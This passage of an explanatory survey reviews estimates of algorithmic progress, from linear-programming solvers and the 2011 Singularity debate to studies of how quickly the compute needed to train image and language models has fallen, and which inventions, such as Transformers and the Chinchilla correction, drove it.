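Counting steps also misses a lot of real improvement. Koch and colleagues report that theoretical progress in linear programming was quite limited after 2001, but solvers still became nine times faster through better engineering and a better choice among known methods. Some of the families that Sherry and Thompson record as stagnant may have improved in the same way. Even so, their survey is the best evidence against the general claim that algorithms improve faster than hardware, since this was true for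 a large minority of problems but not for most.

### Compression, the brain and the Singularity

In 2011 these numbers became part of an argument about the Singularity, a predicted point when machines become more intelligent than people and technology advances beyond human control. Members of a mailing list on general AI had suggested that the Singularity might not come soon, because software was not improving exponentially. One of them, Matt Mahoney, pointed out that data compression had improved only linearly over 14 years on a standard set of files.

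The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in *Is Software Improving Exponentially?* (2011) that compression was the wrong example for judging software progress. He granted that word processors had not improved exponentially. He thought scientific computing and the libraries that let a small team reuse earlier teams' work were what mattered for AI, and that these were improving dramatically. Some of his evidence doesn't separate software from hardware. For example, he mentions what researchers could do with a laptop's graphics chip, but much of that was due to the chip itself. A reader who was a longtime programmer disagreed about tools, saying that one could write commercial software with the same text editor in 1991 and in 2011. Another commenter said that satisfiability and related solvers had improved significantly since the 1990s on the same hardware, but conceded that two data points could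 not establish an exponential trend.

Mahoney's example is also weaker than it looks, because no program can losslessly compress a file below the amount of information it contains. As compressors approach that limit, improvements in file size have to slow down, however good the new methods are. Mahoney's measure also leaves out computation. A compressor that reached the old file size with a thousandth of the computation would be a large advance in algorithms, but it would not show up in his results.

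The better-known exchange took place that October in *MIT Technology Review*. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that faster hardware would not be enough. Somebody would also have to write the software, which they believed required a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected progress to become harder as that understanding deepened, an effect they called the complexity brake. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted the Singularity for 2045, replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He cited the President's advisers and Grötschel's planning model as evidence that software was also improving exponentially.

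Kurzweil's example was accurate but unusual, since the average linear program had improved a thirteenth as much and progress had stalled seven years before he wrote. It also did not answer the question Allen and Greaves had raised. Dantzig's method could in principle have solved the planning model from 1947 onwards, and later work made it faster. In 2011 nobody had even a slow program with human-level intelligence, so the rate of improvement on known problems could not show how long it would take to find one.

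## How fast AI models have become cheaper to train

Researchers can time an old solver against a new one because both do the whole job when they run. A neural network, the kind of program behind most of today's AI, must first be trained. Its developers write a training method, and a computer follows it to adjust the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network does well on examples. More training compute usually produces a better network, so to compare two methods fairly, researchers work out how much compute each needs to reach the same level of performance.

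### Matching AlexNet

The simplest approach is to pick one level of performance and find the least computation needed to train a model to that level each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for image classification in 2020. Their benchmark was AlexNet, which in 2012 had the best results on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They re-implemented popular later networks and measured how much training computation each one needed to match it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the requirement fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, which is a factor of 1.7 per year, or a halving about every 15 months. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same period, about a quarter of the gain from better methods.

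This approach needs few assumptions, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the answer could depend on the choice of benchmark. Hernandez and Brown's other results suggest that it does. In English-to-French translation, a network from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computation, a factor of 3.9 a year. The target accuracy may matter too, because AlexNet's accuracy was easy to reach by 2019, and a method that saves a lot of computation on a large network may save little on one that only has to match AlexNet.

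Some researchers measure progress by data instead of computation. Dorner (2021) studied programs that learn video games and simulated physical tasks by trial and error, and found that the practice they needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months. This is also progress in software, but a program that needs half as much practice may use more computation for each attempt.

### A hundred image classifiers

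Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one formula to networks at many performance levels, so they didn't have to choose a single level. Their 2022 paper, summarized in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, used a hundred image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by 2.5 each year. This is well above the figure of 1.7 for AlexNet, even though both figures are for the same task.

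Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, computation and data each contributed to the improvement in accuracy. These contributions are hard to separate because, as in the SAT time-leap challenge, the value of a better algorithm depends on the computer it runs on. They therefore used the Shapley value, a tool from game theory that averages a factor's contributions over every order in which the factors could be added. In the SAT challenge, the new solvers added 37 solved problems on the old computer and 74 on the new one, so their Shapley value is 55.5 problems, and the new computer accounts for the other 55.5. For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to computation and 10 to 30 per cent to data.

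### A formula for language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, extended the approach to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests of 25 models. The analysis required each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and score on one of three standard collections of text, and 231 models had all four. Two of the collections come from Wikipedia and the third is the Penn Treebank. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the largest used over 100 million times as much training compute as the smallest. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from any paper, so that a series of similar models would not count too heavily.

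A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its score is the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, that relates the loss *L* to the size of the model and its training data:

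*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of these losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

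The formula as it stands has no place for better methods. Ho and colleagues added them by supposing that each year's methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it does. They replaced *N* and *D* with an effective number of parameters *N*′ and an effective amount of data *D*′:

*N*′ = *N* × e^(*n*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*′ = *D* × e^(*d*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *n* and *d* are the rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two gains multiply and the compute needed halves every ln 2/(*n* + *d*) years. For example, if effective parameters doubled every two years and effective data doubled every year, their product would grow by a factor of 2.83 a year, and the training compute needed to reach a fixed loss would halve every eight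 months.

They tested about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the loss of the model left out. The version they chose uses different constants *A* and *B* for each collection of text but the same rates of progress for all. It omits *E*, which they could not estimate precisely from the data and which made no practical difference to the halving time. The predictions accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the losses.

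The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The ten best versions together gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Ho and colleagues also split the data at different years to check whether the pace had changed. They found faster progress after the start of 2017 than before it, but little difference with other splits, and did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up.

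All these figures are for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem at length.

### Why added computation still contributed more

Ho and colleagues found that algorithms for language models improved much faster than hardware, but that added computation contributed more to the models' performance than better algorithms did. Both can be true because developers used better chips and also spent far more on computation.

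Epoch AI estimates that between 2014 and 2023, better pre-training algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more computation would have. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years, the pace Epoch AI uses for comparison, would have improved only 23-fold. The remaining factor of about 44,000 in compute growth came mainly from larger budgets. Algorithms therefore contributed almost 1,000 times as much as better chips, but only about 1/45 as much as chips and budgets together.

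Ho and colleagues got a similar result using Shapley values, which attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the performance gains to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The shares depend on which models one compares. Algorithms account for about 41 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to one from 2016, but only about 19 per cent from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. The fitted rate of algorithmic progress did not fall after about 2018, so the second share is most likely lower because spending on computation jumped around then.

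The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold saving, partly because nobody in 2014 was training language models at a large enough scale for such a comparison. Ho and colleagues also warn that better methods and larger budgets arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. And the formula cannot distinguish between learning more from the same text and training on better text.

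A bigger problem may be that the formula treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time, although some clearly have better algorithms and data than others. Anson Ho describes this objection, raised by the economist Parker Whitfill, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Whitfill argued that changes in the mix of laboratories in the data could look like progress in the whole field or hide it, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, which made little difference. With updated data, the central estimate is still about threefold a year, but the interval has widened to between 1.5 and 64.

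### Many benchmarks on one scale

By 2023, predicting Wikipedia text was no longer what most people wanted from a language model. Newer tests of mathematics, science and programming were closer to what they wanted, but models often reached the top score within a year or two, too soon to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve, and is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty. This allows models released far apart in time to be compared, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

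They estimated algorithmic progress from capability using the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is the capability gained from more computation alone, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated an average *k* of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

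This result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only 12 models. If more computation adds little capability, better algorithms must explain most of the observed improvement. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold progress a year, whereas Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Across the families, the plausible range runs from no progress to fiftyfold progress a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

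The central estimate also depends on the choice of models. It rose to 9 times a year with the models that had the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones. A third method, closer to that of Hernandez and Brown, directly compared the computation used by models of similar capability. Its central estimate was about 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

### Catching up with last year's models

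The highest of the well-known estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after the first model reaches that level. For each of several levels on an index of general ability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year (halving every 2 months) on a weighted average of the lines, and by a factor of 16 a year (halving every 2.9 months) on the median line.

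For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model in its Qwen3 series about seven and a half months after one from its Qwen2.5 series. The later model was better and took about a tenth as much compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year.

A critic objected that the result came mostly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for weaker methods with huge amounts of computation. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the next competent model will look like a large advance. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band as Grok 3 about a week later with far less computation, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. When Scher removed both inefficient models, however, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew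 the claim that the two models explained most of the result and agreed that three times a year was too low for catching up, but still thought the method unreliable.

That doubt is reasonable. One of Scher's levels implies a fall by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Epoch AI's review includes a more extreme case: OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the factor would be 5^12, or about 244 million. Scher put little weight on such outliers. He estimated an overall factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

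Even an accurate catch-up rate would not show how much more the leading developer can do with a fixed budget over time. Later developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. This saves the later developer compute, but someone had to train the larger model first, and the usual count of the smaller model's training compute leaves that out. Newer models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the index. And reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can reach a score with less training because they use more computation on each answer. These effects make the catch-up rate a flawed guide to progress in the most advanced models, though not necessarily to how soon a dangerous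 ability will spread.

### Estimates from prices

Developers increasingly keep their training compute secret, but they have to publish their prices, so a fall in the price of a given result may be a sign of progress in algorithms. However, such a fall mostly concerns the computation needed to run a finished model rather than to train it.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest available price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To exclude the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no seller can charge much more than the computation costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three a year for algorithms.

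The trend varied widely. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The fall was also almost half as large across all models as across only those that gave the best value for money.

Other price estimates differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* had found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because newer models use many more tokens for each answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, counted the whole cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found a 13-fold fall a year. The price of a new level of performance fell 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They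 suggest that the fall slows because companies can charge a premium only briefly, while nobody else sells the same ability. Dividing the factor of 13 by the yearly improvement in hardware leaves a factor of about 9, but that still includes the effect of the shrinking premium.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest figure. Its price index for the whole market, built from 21,024 posted prices and adjusted for quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of 2.1. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest way to reach each score, which a careful buyer would use, and that probably explains some of the difference. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the index by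 0.49 log points a year but hardly affected the ranking of the models.

### The current estimate, and hardware for comparison

Some of the lower estimates agree closely, but they aren't directly comparable, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8 months from Epoch AI for pre-training compute, 7.5 months from Gundlach and colleagues for the cost of running models, and 6 months from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose figure is a guess.

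In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, Ho's best guess is that training efficiency, including the later stages of training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. He cautions that his estimate might change from day to day. A simpler comparison gives a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of two to five times a year. Ho also notes that tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs do not look that different. Better training data may explain part of such a gain, and so may methods that save more compute at larger scales.

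GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, models whether AI research could accelerate itself with a fixed supply of chips. The research did so in 49 per cent of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other source.

The table compares these estimates with hardware price-performance. The hardware figure is the conventional two-year doubling for years before 2023 and Epoch AI's measurement for AI chips for later years. The two price rows already include the effect of cheaper hardware, so multiplying them by the last column would count that effect twice.

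| What became cheaper | Years | Fall, times a year | Hardware price-performance, times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute to match AlexNet (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 1.41 |
| Training compute for image classifiers (Erdil and Besiroglu) | up to 2022 | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| Pre-training compute for language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 1.41 |
| Training compute for a given capability (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) | 1.49 |
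| Training compute to catch up with an earlier model (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.49 |
| All training compute, best guess (Epoch AI) | early 2026 | 10 (2–50) | 1.49 |
| Computation to run a model (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.49 |
| Lowest price of a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 2023–2026 | 13 | 1.49 |
| Market prices adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 2.1 | 1.49 |

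## Which inventions made language models cheaper to train

Most estimates of progress in language models come from comparing models that different laboratories trained in different years. These comparisons can show that newer models need less computation, but not which inventions reduced it. The estimated rate of progress may also be wrong, because laboratories decide how much text and computation to use after seeing how well their methods work.

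Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this affects the formula behind Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. If the laboratories with the best methods also collect the most text, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes the amount of text but not the quality of each laboratory's methods, so it attributes too much of the models' performance to text and underestimates progress. If laboratories with weak methods compensate by using huge amounts of text, the formula overestimates progress. Whitfill saw plausible reasons for both patterns.

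The estimated rate of progress may be too high. It is calculated by dividing by β, the exponent that sets how quickly loss falls as training data grows. Ho and colleagues put β at around 0.04, while controlled experiments had found about 0.37, which would make the yearly rate about nine times smaller. Effective data that seemed to grow 2.5-fold a year would then grow by only about 10 per cent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low β to the scale of the models in their data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year could look like 16.5 or 93 per cent, depending on whether laboratories with better methods used more data or less. He suggests, among other remedies, running experiments in which researchers choose the method and the amount of computation themselves.

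### Removing one invention at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reports such experiments on inventions from 2012 to 2023, the period Ho and colleagues had studied. Gundlach also led the study of falling prices for benchmark results.

They first used ablation, replacing one invention in a modern network with its predecessor and measuring how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. If it needed 1.5 times as much, the invention had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. The network was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but it had only 3.6 million parameters. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

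| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of the older layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

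Inventions in normalization, optimizers, position encoding and activation functions each saved less than half of the computation needed for training. Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers, and an optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters during training. Position encoding records where each token is in the text. An activation function is a simple curve that the network applies to its intermediate results.

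Together, these inventions saved less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The shortfall depends on the method of comparison. These figures come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 instead of 1.33.

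The study also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier ones. A Transformer uses a calculation called attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones, so it can process a whole passage at once during training. The separate gains, including the one from LSTM to Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

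A likely reason is that the parts of a network suit one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Someone who tests old parts one at a time in a new design will therefore overrate each new part.

The experiments left out some inventions that are hard to test in small models. From other studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. They also included factors of 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a combined factor of about 76. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period, which is 290 times as large.

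### A gain that grows with the budget

The gap could close if some inventions save a larger share of the computation in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues call these inventions scale-dependent. The compute-equivalent gain of such an invention changes with the training budget, so a test on a small model measures the gain at only one budget.

To find the curve, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All the models learned from the same collection of web text, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a power law to the best loss that each design reached with a training compute of *C* FLOP:

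LSTM: *L* = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

Transformer in the style of 2017: *L* = 1.9 + 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as the budget grows. The modern Transformer's exponent is 0.093, close to the 2017 version's, so later refinements hardly changed how quickly the loss falls.

An LSTM trained with *C*′ FLOP matches a Transformer trained with *C* FLOP when 39.7 × *C*′^(−0.067) equals 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089). Solving for *C*′ and dividing by *C* gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.000077 × *C*^0.328. Every tenfold increase in *C* roughly doubles the gain. The last column of the table spreads the gain evenly over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

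| Transformer's training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Equivalent rate, times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 14 | 1.27 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 62 | 1.46 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 280 | 1.67 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1,300 | 1.92 |

All four rates describe the same invention. Hardware usually doubles every two years, or improves by a factor of 1.41 a year, which is faster than the first rate and slower than the other three.

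The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how quickly training compute grows after an invention. Suppose two laboratories switch from LSTMs to Transformers on the same day and neither improves its methods again. If one keeps its compute budget constant, its gain over an LSTM stays the same. The other increases its training compute fivefold a year, so its gain grows by a factor of 5^0.328, or 1.7, each year. Comparing the second laboratory's models with LSTMs would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress, even though no new algorithms were introduced during that period.

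Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of growing Transformers that use mixture of experts. The models' efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers, because the estimated gain from mixture of experts is always a factor of 2.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would be misled in this way, because their data include many models from after 2018 with different budgets. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same budget, the formula should show no progress. That is right in principle, but as the commenter also noted, budgets grew over time in the data, so there are few earlier and later models with the same budget to compare.

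### The balance between model size and data

The other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divided computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional computation into a larger model. By their rule, a developer with ten times the computation should use 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that this rule led developers to train models on too little text. By the formula they fitted, named after their model Chinchilla, the same developer should use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much text.

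Gundlach and colleagues used the two published rules to calculate the benefit, without training new models. Their equation gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 1.2 at 10^20, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, which may be one reason nobody corrected it sooner.

They then reconstructed the progress up to 2023 for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, with Kaplan's division of the budget, contributes a factor of 352. Correcting the division contributes 3.7, and the inventions that help equally at every scale contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the gain and the Transformer alone for 72 per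 cent. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

### What this means for hardware and software

According to Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, while hardware that doubles in performance every two years improves 32-fold in ten years. Someone training small models could therefore reasonably say that software had lagged behind. The largest developers gained thousands-fold from the same published inventions, far more than from better chips.

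But the largest developers gained that much only because they kept increasing their training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures from the first version of the paper, estimates that their algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from a single change, the switch to Transformers.

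Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the difference, since most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. At Epoch AI's growth rates for chips and spending, better chips alone would have increased the Transformer's advantage on the fitted curves by 12 per cent a year, and higher spending alone by about 50 per cent. Much of what Ho and colleagues counted as progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on investors' willingness to pay for larger training runs.

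Readers disagreed about what this implies for AI systems that might improve their own software on a fixed supply of chips. In the comments on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the paper, one reader argued that such progress would peter out because all but two improvements had been small. Another replied that if two changes of slope had produced nearly all the progress, nobody could say what a third would do. Forethought thinks the evidence could support either view. Past progress at a fixed budget looks slower than people had believed, but future budgets may be large enough for people to notice inventions they couldn't have noticed before.

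### How far to trust the curves

The experiments were much smaller than the training runs to which their results were applied. Anson Ho, first author of the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepted the argument in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, but objected to extending the curves by five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents lead to large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case.

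The 2017 results that introduced the Transformer offer a check at intermediate scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) used them to compare Transformers with the best earlier translation systems. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well as a system trained with 7.7 × 10^19, a 23-fold gain. A larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly matched a system that had used about 50 times as much. The fitted curves give a gain of about 90 at the smaller Transformer's budget. Some discrepancy is expected, because translation is a different task and the earlier systems were stronger than a plain LSTM. Even so, the Transformer's real advantage in 2017 may have been smaller than the curves suggest.

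The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They used a generic design that would have been available in 2012, and they concede that more tuning might have improved the LSTM's slope. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same training compute. Other networks that read text in order may therefore not share the older design's disadvantage.

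Mixture of experts probably provides more than the estimated 2-fold gain. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grew with scale. If either study is right, three inventions changed the slope, and the third, mixture of experts, arrived through a series of refinements.

Researchers have also found some smaller changes of slope. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made a Transformer deeper partway through training. This gave a gain over a standard Transformer of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 at 10^25. They agree that most inventions help by a constant factor. Other gains shrink with scale. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the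 advantage of Muon, a popular new optimizer, over AdamW declined as budgets grew, although Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which it held steady.

### Byrnes's account of the progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes draws on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to argue that "algorithmic progress" lumps together several kinds of change. He accepts that the Transformer was a huge advance and that the Chinchilla correction mattered. Apart from these, he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He also puts growth in computation per dollar at about 30 per cent a year, a figure he takes from Epoch AI.

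He puts methods that let models handle long texts in a separate category because he doesn't know how to measure their value. He also separates training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length, since it gives the model new abilities rather than only reducing the computation needed for existing ones. A commenter objected that such training does save computation, because it lets a small model match a larger model trained without it.

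Engineers can also cut training costs by making better use of particular chips. The savings can be large at first, but they are limited because a program can't use more than 100 per cent of a chip's speed. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its training runs drop from 60 to 40 per cent of peak speed because some chips sit idle until others finish, and its engineers get the figure back to 60. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain from software, while outsiders already credit the new chips with their full speed. Another commenter collected figures showing that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used 30 to 55 per cent of peak speed, with no steady rise. This suggests that much of this engineering only prevents losses.

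Byrnes thinks better training data explains much of the rest. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. He didn't measure these factors but chose them to show that his account could fit.

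Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from better training recipes and better text separately. They took one published recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold per year), measured on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain (1.51-fold per year). On this evidence, the recipes improved more slowly than hardware. The models were small, however, and careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from almost any text.

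Better training data can't explain all of Ho and colleagues' estimate, because they measured how well models predict fixed collections of text. Better data improves those predictions less than it improves benchmark scores, so it matters more for the estimates based on benchmarks.

Another commenter complained that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six inventions when the field had produced more than 40, and listed many from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One of the paper's authors replied that most of the advances people had in mind came after mid-2023, when both their study and Ho's end. That is fair, but it means the study provides little evidence about the past three years. Byrnes had made some allowance for the missing inventions by raising his own estimate for learning algorithms to 10, from a range of 3 to 5.

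### Could a search have found these inventions?

Several of the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested would suit genetic programming, which works through small changes. Swapping one activation function for another or moving a normalization step takes a few lines of code, and the benefit shows up in a model that trains quickly. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced the development of 36 inventions used in two leading models. Half of them could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed to use more than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or more computation than it took to train GPT-2. But in the reconstruction for 2023, all the inventions that help equally at every scale together contributed only a factor of 2.6, compared with 352 for the switch to Transformers.

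The Chinchilla correction is just as easy to write down, since it changes only the ratio of text to parameters, but its benefit is hard for a fitness function to measure. Candidates trained with 10^19 FLOP would have scored almost the same under either rule, and testing them at a scale where the difference is large would have required a very expensive training run for each one. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements that help most at scale generally take the most computation to find and confirm. The opposite error is also common. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

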